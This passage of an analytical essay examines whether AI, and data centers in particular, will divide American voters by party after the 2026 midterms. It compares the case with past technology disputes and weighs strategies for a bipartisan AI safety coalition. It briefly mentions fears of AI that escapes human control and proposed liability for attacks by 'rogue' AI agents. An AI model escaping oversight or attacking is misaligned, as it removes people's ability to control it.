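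Opposing data centers did not protect Republicans from defeat. In Michigan, Rogers had supported a pause on data centers but lost to Abdul El-Sayed, who backed a local moratorium. In Ohio, Husted lost to Sherrod Brown after sponsoring a bill meant to keep data centers from raising household electricity costs. The House had passed a version of the bill in September, but it had then failed in the Senate.

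The super PACs' record supports the same conclusion. In the closest races, most of the Republicans backed by either network lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites. Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation, but the Republicans it backed also did badly. A national swing against Republicans would produce this pattern regardless of the candidates' views on AI.

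Data centers probably still helped some Democrats by giving them a local example for a broader argument about prices and corruption. The issue may have decided a very close race somewhere. To test this, researchers could compare Republican losses in otherwise similar districts with and without planned data centers, or check whether Republicans who supported AI did worse than other Republicans in districts that voted similarly in 2024.

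Newsweek's scorecard is more informative about elite polarization. Republicans in Congress averaged 3.64 on data centers and Democrats averaged 1.97, a difference of 1.67 on a scale that spans 4 points. The two parties' averages were close on AI safety, regulation, jobs and the economy, and national security.

That finding has two weaknesses. Congress has voted on few AI safety bills, so members may have similar scores because they have not yet had to choose. And two parties can have the same average even if one is united and the other is split between skeptics and boosters. Still, the finding fits what Jacobson and colleagues found in 2021, that state legislators from the two parties were close on general concern about AI and further apart on particular uses of it.

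### Since the election

Opposition to data centers continued after the campaign ads stopped. In a Rasmussen Reports poll published on November 23, 57% of voters said they would oppose one near them (*57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*).

Several incoming governors, including Keisha Lance Bottoms of Georgia and Hannah Pingree of Maine, called for a pause in data center construction and now have to decide whether to follow through. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa had urged her opponent, Governor Greg Abbott, to impose a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions, and James Talarico, the state's new Democratic senator, wants to end the sales tax exemption. The races in Kansas and Alaska were undecided two days after the election, but candidates who wanted moratoriums appeared likely to win there too.

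Trump has not settled on one message about AI risk. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails," as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation," Bloomberg reported. McKenzie Wilson, a strategist at the progressive firm Blue Rose Research, warned Democrats before the election that Trump might suddenly change sides on data centers, as he often has on unpopular issues.

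## Which conditions came before a lasting divide, and which of them AI meets

The 2026 elections left American voters with a clear partisan gap on data centers and smaller gaps on AI safety. Earlier disputes over technology give some idea of whether such gaps last. The table compares ten of these disputes on seven conditions. Six of the conditions should push parties apart. The seventh, visible burdens on places that vote for both parties, should work against a divide. A dispute counts as divided if supporters of different parties held clearly different views for at least five years. The table leaves out industrial robots because hardly anyone organized against them.

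| Condition | Machines, Britain | Nuclear, US | Nuclear, West Germany | Recombinant DNA, US | GM crops, EU | GM food, US | Stem cells, US | Climate, US | Fluoridation, US to 2020 | Vaccines, US since 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party leaders took opposed positions and kept repeating them | No | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A group already allied with one party led the cause | No | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
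| The remedy touched an old party dispute | No | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| The technology's owners became identified with one party | No | No | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Costs fell visibly on places that vote for both parties | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| The issue stayed salient for more than one election | No | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
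| The electoral system let a new party form | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| **Divided by party** | No | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

These entries are judgments, and a reader could reasonably change several of them.

### Party leaders and their allies

Party leaders took opposed positions in every divided case and in none of the undivided ones. How often leaders repeat their positions also seems to matter. Most House Democrats voted against preempting state GM labeling laws in 2015, but few voters noticed, and public opinion never split by party. Vaccines fit this pattern less well, because Trump recommended them and the parties' leaders disagreed mainly about mandates. O'Brian's work on abortion also suggests that voters' views can line up before leaders take sides.

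AI partly meets this condition. Trump promoted data centers, and Democrats campaigned against them. But less than a year earlier, state leaders of both parties had been competing to attract them, according to *The GOP's Data Center Panic* (Elliott, 2026). *Republicans scramble to remake their stance on data centers* (Weigel, 2026) argued that each party was turning populist on the issue only in states where it was out of power. In Wisconsin, which had a Democratic governor, the Republican candidate to succeed him called his opponent "Data Center David," although their policies hardly differed. The pattern has exceptions, though. Democratic New York paused new projects, and Republican Florida passed a law in May that lets communities reject them.

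Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, found a similar pattern in other countries. They collected about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026, and used a language model to classify the ones that connected AI with work. Among parties of similar ideology, those in government were more likely to call AI an opportunity and those in opposition to call it a threat. If parties' positions depend on whether they hold office, those positions may change when they gain or lose power. The Democrats who have just won the governorships of Texas and Ohio will be an early test of this.

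Groups already allied with a party led the cause on stem cells and climate. *Economic Interests, Partisan Politics, and Environmental Polarization* models the split over environmental law by adding new interest groups to the parties, and Karol (2019), in *Red, Green, and Blue*, argues that such groups and parties change each other. But a divide can form without such an alliance. Opinion on COVID-19 vaccines split before Kennedy brought his followers to the Republicans, and West Germany's antinuclear movement had no allied party until it helped found one.

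Environmental groups, which have leaned Democratic since the 1980s, oppose many data centers, but they do so alongside farmers and ranchers. Karol finds that legislators' personal characteristics matter most before party coalitions absorb an issue, and by that standard AI as a whole still looks like a new issue. In 2026 a candidate's ideology did not predict their position on AI as it would on abortion or immigration, according to PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*.

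### Old disputes and the technology's owners

In all three divided American cases, the remedy involved an old dispute: stem cells (abortion), climate (regulation of business), and vaccines (government power). West German nuclear power is the exception, because parties on both the left and the right had supported the reactors.

Data centers may be turning into an environmental issue, which would connect them to a dispute that already divides the parties. *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) reports that the share of Americans who were very or extremely concerned about AI's environmental impact rose from 41% to 53% in a year, with Democrats accounting for much of the increase. But tax breaks and electricity bills matter to many voters who don't think of themselves as environmentalists.

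The technology's owners became identified with one party only in the climate dispute, so the evidence for this condition is limited. AI companies partly meet it. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), an article by survey researchers in The Conversation, suggests that Republicans' connections with an unpopular industry hurt them. Karol, quoted in The Jerusalem Post, saw Republicans increasingly recognizing that they needed some distance from big technology companies. In the Texas Senate race, each side accused the other of taking the industry's money.

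AI companies have critics in both parties. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* quotes Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, expressing much the same fear of the companies' political power. The companies still give money to both parties.

### Costs in both parties' places

The earlier cases give little support for the idea that parties avoid dividing over a technology when it burdens both parties' voters. Only the two nuclear disputes clearly met that condition. The idea is consistent with the modest partisan gap in the United States, but not with what happened in West Germany. The parties there divided even though residents fought nuclear plants at Wyhl and Wackersdorf, both in states that conservatives governed.

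Data centers meet the condition better than any earlier technology. *Here's all the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm elections* (Levy, 2026) describes a $165 billion complex that Oracle and OpenAI are building in New Mexico. An environmental group challenged its well permits, and a Republican candidate for county commission, a lawyer from a pecan-farming family, said farmers and ranchers feared for their water rights. *AI data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Clayton Tucker became the first Democrat elected Texas agriculture commissioner since 1986. He credited his win to his promise to fight data centers, which ranchers saw as a threat to their water.

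UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026) found that Republicans opposed a local data center by 52% to 18%, and even Trump's strongest supporters did by 42% to 25%. Democratic opposition was 24 points higher than Republican opposition, at 76%. Washington Examiner's *AI data centers spur anger across the political spectrum* had described the parties' voters as "all but indistinguishable" on data centers in an October 2025 Marquette University poll. Marquette asked whether the costs outweighed the benefits, not about local construction, so the size of the change is uncertain. Still, shared costs seem to have turned most Republicans against local projects without preventing a gap between the parties. Such costs may do more to limit how firmly a party can support the technology than to keep its voters close to the other party's.

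### Several elections, or a new party

Climate change and, in West Germany, nuclear power remained campaign issues for decades. An issue's prominence may be partly a result of a divide, though, since parties keep raising issues that help them. AI has mattered in only one national election, and even then data centers were not among the top issues for most voters, according to the Associated Press. McGuire (2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, predicts that AI will be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election. That would require a far larger rise in prominence than the one in 2026.

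In the 33 parliaments that Chueri and Törnberg studied, AI's effect on work was still a minor subject, but attention to it grew quickly. Multiplying the share of speeches about AI by the share of those that concerned work gives:

2023: 1.06% × 18.0% = 0.19% of all speeches

January–April 2026: 1.70% × 33.8% = 0.57%

The electoral systems of West Germany and several of the countries that blocked GM crops allowed new parties to form. The US system makes this much harder. *Artificial Debates*, a blog post by a Hungarian writer, predicts that some politician will build a movement to ban AI. It cites a British survey in which the two most worried groups made up 45% of the population, but worry alone doesn't make an issue a priority for voters.

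In countries with many parties, a divide over AI and jobs could form between existing parties of the left and right, without a new party. According to Chueri and Törnberg, radical-left parties treated AI as a threat to work in about nine in ten of the speeches where they took a clear view. Liberal, conservative and radical-right parties called it an opportunity in 80% to 86% of theirs.

### Data centers, jobs, children and catastrophic risk

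The answers differ across disputes about AI, so the next table judges four of them separately for the United States.

| Condition | Data centers | Jobs | Children's safety | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party leaders took opposed positions and kept repeating them | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| A group already allied with one party leads the cause | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| The remedy touches an old party dispute | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
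| The technology's owners are identified with one party | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Costs fall visibly on places that vote for both parties | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| The issue has stayed salient for more than one election | Partly | No | No | No |
| The electoral system lets a new party form | No | No | No | No |

Data centers have the widest partisan gap in Congress and the most local opposition in both parties. The parties' voters may therefore keep disagreeing about how strongly to oppose them, with few in either party eager to have one nearby.

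The dispute over jobs is the most likely to follow the old left-right divide, because the remedies include taxes, workers' rights and public spending. But American voters and politicians do not fit that divide neatly. In 2023, people who expected AI to replace workers leaned Republican, while Republican leaders have since promoted AI. Democrats also work in occupations more exposed to AI, according to Bloom and Makridis. In the parliamentary speeches, only 2.3% of proposed responses involved compensating workers, while 55.2% involved investment and support for adoption. Parties were arguing about whether to speed up or restrain AI before many people had lost jobs to it.

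Children's safety shows the least sign of dividing the parties. Republican governors defended their own states' protections in 2025, and City Journal, a conservative magazine, lists children's safety among the reasons part of the right opposes AI. The main risk of division comes from bills that combine children's safety with other issues. McGuire notes that in March 2026 the White House proposed federal child safety measures together with preemption of state AI laws. A party-line vote in Congress on such a package would be weak evidence of what members think about protecting children.

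On catastrophic risk, the parties' voters differ mainly in how serious they think the danger is. Politicians have hardly had to take sides. In late September, the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election concerned electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). The parties' voters were also close on GM food in 2016 and on climate change in 1997, but only climate change later divided them, so a small gap before the important votes doesn't show whether an issue will become divisive.

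### Dropping one case at a time

In the first table, the disputes over West German nuclear power, stem cells, climate and vaccines clearly divided by party, while those over British machines, recombinant DNA, American GM food and fluoridation before 2020 clearly did not. If "partly" entries count as "no," party leaders taking opposite sides is the only condition that perfectly separates the two groups. If they count as "yes," lasting salience also separates them perfectly.

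Opposed leaders still separate the groups whichever case is left out. The other conditions are less stable:

- Without West Germany, the old party dispute also separates the groups, provided "partly" counts as "no."
- Without climate, no divided case is left in which the owners became identified with one party, so the condition has no support at all.
- Without West Germany, the same is true of an electoral system that lets new parties form.
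- An allied group separates the groups only if both West Germany and vaccines are left out.

Leaving out any single undivided case does not change the results. The result for party leaders is less impressive than it looks because leaders taking opposing sides is nearly the same thing as elite polarization. Leaders' positions may help predict whether voters will split, but they do not explain why the leaders took sides.

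### Limits of the comparison

Some of this pattern could be chance. There are 70 ways to pick four cases out of eight. If a condition were present in four of the eight clear cases at random, the chance that it matched the divided ones exactly would be 1 in 70. With seven such conditions, the chance that at least one did so would be at most:

7 × 1/70 = 10%

Judging the conditions after the outcomes are known makes the two more likely to match, by an unknown amount. For example, the table has "partly" for fluoridation and "yes" for vaccine mandates under the old party dispute condition, although both are compulsory medicine. Someone filling in the table in 1960, when the John Birch Society was attacking fluoridation, might well have written "yes" for fluoridation too.

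The cases are also famous, and famous cases are usually ones people fought over. Hans Noel, a political scientist at Georgetown University, said in Axios' *Could robots make us even more polarized?* (2017) that new issues usually get drawn into partisan debates or "remain unexciting to everyone." Nanotechnology is one of the unexciting issues, and there must be many more. A fair sample would include them and would probably make lasting divides look rarer.

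The cases are also not independent. Environmental groups took part in several of them, and Kennedy campaigned against both fluoridation and vaccines. Timing could also explain the divides. All three American cases that divided by party did so after the mid-1990s, when the parties were moving apart on many issues, so perhaps any prominent dispute would have divided them. The best evidence against this is GM food, which reached state ballots and Congress between 2012 and 2016 without dividing voters by party, but it is only one counterexample.

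### Is AI too different to compare?

AI is a general-purpose technology, so people may form separate opinions about chatbots, weapons and data centers instead of one opinion about AI. Saunders, in *AIPolitics 18*, argues that AI cuts across the party coalitions. That fairly describes 2026, but issues that start this way can still come to divide the parties from each other. Abortion once divided each party internally in California's legislature. Climate policy covers power plants, cars and farms, yet people came to see it as one issue that belonged to one side.

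People in both parties also use AI every day. In early 2026, 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used it frequently at work, according to Bloom and Makridis. That familiarity should make it harder for a politician to cast AI as the other side's technology. But people who use a technology can still disagree about what the government should do about it. The parties split over climate although nearly everyone used gasoline and electricity, and over vaccines although most Republicans had been vaccinated as children.

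AI changes faster than any of the earlier technologies did. McGuire calculates that if capabilities keep doubling every four months, the best models will be about 250 times more capable by the 2028 election. Positions that parties take now may soon be out of date. Battiston and colleagues suggest that AI's uncertain effects may keep it from following the pattern of past economic shocks. Opinion has already changed sides once. In 2017 Kahan found slightly more concern about AI among conservatives, according to Axios, and called it a "wild card." This is a good reason to distrust forecasts based on today's gaps, but a weaker reason to expect agreement, because a sudden event can also divide people quickly, as the pandemic did.

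The last difference is rivalry with China, which gives both parties a reason to want a strong AI industry. Lissner (2026), a former foreign policy official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, describes American primacy in AI as a central aim of Trump's second term. *Newsweek Maps Congress on AI as Putin Aide Warns on Trade* (2026) reports that the average Democrat in Congress scored 3.9 on national security and the average Republican 4.4, on Newsweek's scale where 5 is most favorable to AI. Republican candidates have stressed China more than Democratic ones, but a Democratic strategist quoted in Washington Examiner's *GOP gives candidates room to break on data centers* thought the argument would not persuade voters.

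Trade competition with other countries helped keep both of Britain's parties supporting textile machines. Competition with China could likewise keep the American parties from dividing over AI, by giving both a reason to reject limits on it.

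## What the record means for coalitions behind AI safety policy

In the earlier disputes, a party's position often depended on which groups campaigned for a cause and whether those groups already belonged to the party's coalition. AI safety policy means rules intended to prevent severe harm, such as requirements for testing and incident reporting, or limits on development. It has potential supporters in both parties, but most of them care more about other issues.

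### Who might join, and what they want

The table simplifies, since every group has members who disagree.

| Group | Main aims | Shared with safety researchers | Possible conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers | Keep advanced AI under human control | – | They disagree about whether to pause development |
| Unions | Bargaining power, copyright, limits on AI at work | Human oversight, company liability | Some members build data centers |
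| Religious conservatives | Protect family, faith and human dignity | Limits on replacing people with machines | Many distrust federal regulators |
| Parents' groups | Protect children from harmful chatbots | Testing before release, liability | A law on children alone might satisfy them |
| Data center opponents | Lower bills, clean water, local control | Slower expansion | A project that moves elsewhere no longer affects them |
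| Populists of the left | Curb corporate power, share the profits | Limits on AI companies | They may want public ownership, which repels Republicans |
| Populists of the right | Curb big technology companies, defend states' powers | Limits on AI companies | They resist international agreements |
| Some AI companies | One set of national rules | Some testing and reporting | They want to keep developing AI |

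Many of these groups signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a list of 34 principles that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, helped organize in March. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) lists among its supporters teachers' and actors' unions, the progressive group Public Citizen, Christian organizations, and the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck. The supporters want off switches on powerful systems, labels on AI-generated content, and criminal penalties for executives whose products cause catastrophic harm.

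The research arm of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, endorsed only the "spirit" of the principles and published a separate statement. It listed eight demands, among them stronger collective bargaining, copyright protection and a voice for workers in AI research. It did not mention superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, in any of them. The federation also argued that AI "does not supersede the knowledge, experience, and hands-on work" that many jobs need. Safety researchers, by contrast, worry largely because they expect AI to surpass people at nearly everything. The two groups can support the same rule for now, but they would probably disagree about which rules to give up in a negotiation.

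Testing before release comes closest to a shared demand. The declaration's signers want companies to test chatbots for harms such as encouraging suicidal thoughts, and they want independent reviewers to examine highly autonomous systems before anyone builds them. One agency could do both. But a test for suicide risk would not show whether a model can break into a power grid, so parents could win a law that requires the testing they want but no tests for dangers like that.

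### What cross-party campaigns have achieved

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a short statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck signed it. Susan Rice, who served in the Obama and Biden administrations, and former members of Congress from both parties also signed (Gizmodo, *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development*). The institute soon counted almost 65,000 signatures, but the United States still has no such ban.

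A statement like this could still help keep the parties from dividing. In Kahan and colleagues' HPV vaccine experiment, people with different values disagreed less when experts took unexpected sides, and Bannon and Rice's agreement about AI is similarly unexpected. But partisans listen mainly to their party's leader, and Donald Trump has dismissed such warnings. Signing also doesn't commit anyone to supporting a bill.

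Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a federal program to assess and monitor AI systems. In September 2026, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned that the companies' products could threaten human survival. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that within a week Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote, and other cross-party efforts had appeared or revived. House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act before a recess that lasted past the election. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) also concluded that Congress was unlikely to act before the midterms.

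Something similar happened after Chernobyl, when alarm led to large protests mainly where people had already organized. The senators could respond quickly because they already had a bill, but they still lacked the support of Republican leaders after a week of alarming news.

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that in February 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who argue that building superintelligence would kill everyone. But Sanders has proposed a halt to data centers and public ownership of AI companies, and neither would require anyone to test a model. In Verasight's experiment, Sanders's name also seemed to lower Republican support for the ownership bill.

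Public First, the super PAC network with one arm for each party, has not yet shown results in Congress. Its success will depend on whether the winning candidates it backed in both parties vote for the same safety bill.

Two weeks after the election, many safety advocates turned on Anthropic, one of Public First's main backers. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses the company of racing to build AI that improves itself, even as the company warns that such AI could escape control, and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company." The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) presents the signers as a rare coalition. They include leaders of that center, the Future of Life Institute and PauseAI. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) points out that they also include Guillaume Verdon, who leads a movement for faster AI development. *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*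 (Frank, 2026) reported about 430 signers by the next evening, and the Center for AI Safety's newsletter counted more than 1,000 by November 24.

The signers all oppose Anthropic, but they don't share a policy. The statement proposes no law, and it criticizes Anthropic both for weakening its safety pledges and for lobbying for "self-serving regulation," so people who want more rules and people who want fewer can both agree with it. It is too early to tell whether it will make other companies more careful about advertising their safety or persuade them that cooperating with campaigners doesn't benefit them.

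Campaigners have reasons to be wary of relying on companies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described the whole industry, not just Anthropic, as retreating from earlier promises. But losing the support of every company would also hurt their cause, because one of the main differences between AI and climate politics is that the AI industry is divided.

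### Work quietly with both parties

Politicians can bargain more easily when voters have not yet told them which side to take. For years, safety advocates mostly worked inside companies, governments and think tanks. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits them with transparency rules in Joe Biden's 2023 executive order and testing requirements in the European Union's AI Act. Idaho's law on courtroom software also passed with little public attention, after its sponsor narrowed it.

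Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, makes the fullest case against giving up this approach. He argues in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* that safety advocates have two assets, credibility as experts and support from a public that already wants regulation, and that a badly run campaign could damage both.

Few people defend the results of quiet work. When Trump returned to office, he repealed Biden's AI order, and the EU has postponed parts of the AI Act. Leicht's own example of a success, the Senate's 99 to 1 vote against blocking state AI laws, was not quiet. Leicht credits popular opposition, which Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn used to pressure their colleagues. After an election in which AI super PACs spent heavily, negotiators can probably still settle technical details privately, but not whether Congress regulates AI at all.

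AI Impacts also wants allies in both parties but does not favor secrecy. It recommends recruiting congressional staff from both parties and analysts at liberal and conservative think tanks, and continuing to do so after a partisan gap has opened. It notes that in 1995 only one conservative think tank regularly promoted doubts about climate change, so environmentalists might still have found allies at the others. This is a guess, and Karol's evidence on party coalitions suggests that environmentalists would have had to overcome strong incentives on the Republican side.

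### Build a movement from existing anger

In March 2026 a protest in San Francisco against the race to build advanced AI drew at most a couple of hundred people. Alex McCoy, who organizes on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that far more would turn out over jobs, surveillance, children and data centers. McCoy sees these issues as symptoms of the problem safety researchers describe, which is that a few investors and executives are gaining unaccountable power. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, calls these issues "side roads" to the same destination. In a 2025 survey by the research group Seismic, extinction ranked last among the public's concerns about AI, so a campaign on extinction alone would start with few followers.

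The European campaign against GM crops had allies in government, and supermarkets could drop GM ingredients far more easily than an AI company can drop its main product. Some advocates of an AI pause cite the campaign as evidence that a movement doesn't need huge crowds, but these advantages weaken the comparison.

Leicht has three main objections. People who join because they worry about their bills or jobs may take over the movement and forget about catastrophic risk. Which safety rules are useful also changes faster than slogans can. A campaign to stop AI development at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, would be useless now. And if wealthy donors create a movement, politicians may dismiss even genuine public concern as manufactured.

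The Annenberg surveys support the first objection, since opposition to data centers grew without a matching rise in support for regulating AI. Humans First will test the third objection. It is a conservative group led by Amy Kremer, a former leader of the Tea Party movement, but it began inside the Center for AI Safety, according to The New York Times' *From Indiana to Idaho, a Backlash Against A.I. Gathers Momentum* (2026). Opponents can use that origin against the group, though Kremer's following may make that attack less convincing.

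A larger movement also has less control over its supporters. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had reportedly posted in the online forum of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to development. PauseAI condemned the attack. Transformer argues that organized politics gives angry people a better outlet. That is plausible, but one attack is too little evidence to tell whether campaigning makes violence more or less likely.

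Leicht would prefer separate organizations with narrow aims, such as a group of artists working on copyright. Each could help pass a particular bill without having to speak for AI safety as a whole.

### Ally with the more willing party

Democrats look like the natural partner for AI safety advocates. Their voters are more likely to call AI's risks very serious, and the party has just won control of Congress. Some advocates also argue that people on the left are quicker to see how AI could concentrate power, and that safety researchers came to trust companies too much because they avoided the left. Climate policy offers a precedent for relying on one party, since Democrats passed the Inflation Reduction Act without Republican votes.

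In October, a House Democrat drafted a bill to make it easier to sue AI developers, and the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

Democrats would struggle to pass AI safety laws without Republican votes, at least until Trump's term ends in January 2029. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Democrats could not easily use budget reconciliation to make companies test their models, and Trump could still veto the bill.

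An exclusive alliance with Democrats would give Republicans less reason to cooperate, as happened once environmental groups began endorsing only Democratic presidential nominees. Safety advocates would lose the support of the Republican governors who defended state AI laws in 2025. If Democrats won the presidency and large majorities in Congress in 2028, the strategy might produce a strong law quickly, but that would be too late for anyone who expects dangerous AI before then.

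### Keep catastrophic risk apart from other causes

Some AI safety advocates urge colleagues to stay out of unrelated political disputes. They compare those who join in to an astronomer who warns that an asteroid may hit the Earth and spends her spare time arguing about housing policy. They accept that AI safety is political, since it involves regulating rich companies and negotiating with rival countries. They object to voicing opinions on immigration or the Middle East that drive away supporters without helping the cause.

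AI Impacts makes the same complaint about environmental groups that took liberal positions on other subjects. An invented example shows the cost. Suppose 70% of voters want advanced models tested, and an organization adds positions on two unrelated issues that each divide the public in half. If views on the three are independent, the share who agree with everything is:

0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 17.5%

In practice, people's views on the two added issues tend to be correlated, so the share would be larger than that, but most of those people would belong to one party. People can also support a group they partly disagree with, so fewer would leave than calculated.

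A broad message does not always keep an issue from becoming partisan. Climate campaigners appealed to people to save the planet for everyone's children, but the parties still divided, partly because the remedies threatened particular industries. Limits on AI development would also threaten industries. A coalition that avoids ties to all other causes may also struggle to grow.

As a compromise, PauseAI's American branch welcomes people with any worry about AI as long as they support its proposed solutions. Its organizing director, Felix de Simone, told Transformer that the group wants to avoid the party divide seen on climate. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* similarly recommends meeting people in unions, churches and town halls. Another essay, *The current AI strategic landscape*, suggests that left and right work in parallel without pretending to agree. Of these options, a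 single demand with many separate supporters fits the earlier disputes best, because opponents of embryo research and nuclear power did not all share one ideology, but each campaign had a clear target. The main difficulty for an AI coalition is choosing a demand that would make AI safer.

### How a grievance shapes the rule

Movements tend to win rules that address the specific complaints their supporters made. American critics of GM food argued for a right to know and won a labeling requirement. Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, worried about escaping bacteria and won containment rules. Campaigners against nuclear power argued that there was nowhere to put the waste and won state laws that blocked new plants until there was a way to dispose of it.

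Data center opponents complain about bills, water and land, so they are winning zoning rules, utility tariffs and moratoriums. These measures could slow AI by making computing power scarcer. But a company can build somewhere else, and Trump has complained that Google wants to build in Finland because American permits are too hard to get. A company can also use its existing data centers to train a more dangerous model, and a halt to local construction does not require the company to test that model, report an accident or let anyone inspect its work.

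The bills in Congress also reflect their backers' worries. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of proposals to regulate AI or help it grow. The table covers six that bear on safety. Its sources include Solender; Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026); Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*; and Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

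| Proposal | Supporters | Main requirement | Weakness as safety policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI evaluation program | Hawley and Blumenthal | Federal assessment and monitoring of AI systems | Needs skilled staff and an administration that wants it to work |
| "Kill switch" bill | Representatives Ted Lieu (D) and Nathaniel Moran (R) | A human-operated off switch | Useless if nobody notices the danger in time |
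| Great American AI Act | Representatives Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) | Audits of the leading developers twice a year | Suspends state laws on AI development for three years |
| Duty of care | Senate negotiators from both parties | Proof of reasonable steps to prevent harm, if the commerce secretary asks | The secretary may not ask |
| Disclosure bill | A group of senators | Disclosures enforced by the Federal Trade Commission | Companies may disclose a risk and continue |
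| Liability for AI agents | Hawley | Companies answer for attacks by their agents | Acts mostly after the harm |

People who otherwise favor regulation disagree most about preemption, the overriding of state laws by federal law. AI companies want one national standard, so a federal safety law that set one could give them a reason to accept new duties. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that the Senate's duty-of-care draft would let the government block unsafe models but would also override state laws. When Obernolte and Trahan published their draft in June, unions, consumer advocates and other House Democrats objected within days to its freeze on state laws, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*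 (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about advanced AI. So a bill can have sponsors from both parties and still lack the support of most groups in the potential coalition.

Safety advocates could lose strong state laws, as happened when Congress replaced Vermont's GM labeling law with a weaker one. If AI capabilities kept doubling every four months, as in McGuire's calculation, they would double nine times during the three-year freeze, making the best models 2⁹ = 512 times as capable. Safety advocates would do better to trade away state laws only for federal duties that are at least as strict and that take effect first. New York's RAISE Act, which already covers the most advanced models, is a useful minimum for those duties.

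Liability may have the widest support. Hawley wants it for AI agents, a House Democrat has drafted a broader version, and the Pro-Human declaration's signers ask for it too. In the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), 72% of 1,004 likely voters said AI companies should be legally responsible for harms. The declaration's organizers commissioned the survey, which asked people to choose between opposing statements, so the figure may overstate how firmly people hold the view. Liability is also limited by what a company can pay. If an accident did $1 trillion of damage and the company responsible was worth $100 billion, victims could recover at most a tenth of their losses without insurance, and the company would have too little reason to prevent damage beyond what it could pay.

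### What could survive a change of government

Bills that do not pass before the current Congress ends in early January will have to start again in the next one. Lieu had privately asked Democratic leaders to create a bipartisan committee on AI if they won the House, and they can now do so. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects state laws to keep differing but thinks a federal standard is now possible.

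Executive orders and voluntary promises are the least durable measures. A president can cancel an order in a day, and companies can drop a promise when a competitor does. One-year moratoriums on data centers expire unless legislators renew them. A statute lasts longer because opponents usually need 60 Senate votes to repeal it, but an unsympathetic administration can leave it unenforced. The duty of care is especially vulnerable to nonenforcement because it depends on the commerce secretary requesting proof.

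Measures that several institutions can enforce are less vulnerable to a change of president. If injured people and state attorneys general can sue, a new president cannot simply stop them. Fixed deadlines also help, because a developer required to publish an audit every six months must do so even if no official asks. State laws stay in force when the presidency changes hands, though Congress can override them and Trump's task force can challenge them in court.

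Support from regulated companies may matter as much as legal design. Biotechnology firms came to like Cambridge's rules because permits made local politics predictable. AI developers that had already paid for testing and secure facilities might similarly defend a law that made their competitors do the same. But corporate investment does not guarantee that politicians will protect a policy. Clean-energy companies had invested in Republican districts by 2025, and Congress still cut many of their subsidies. A testing requirement would cost the government much less than those subsidies did, so Congress would have less reason to cut it in a budget bill. The requirement would be safest if Republicans and Democrats had both voted for it, since either party would have to explain why it had changed its mind if it later sought repeal.
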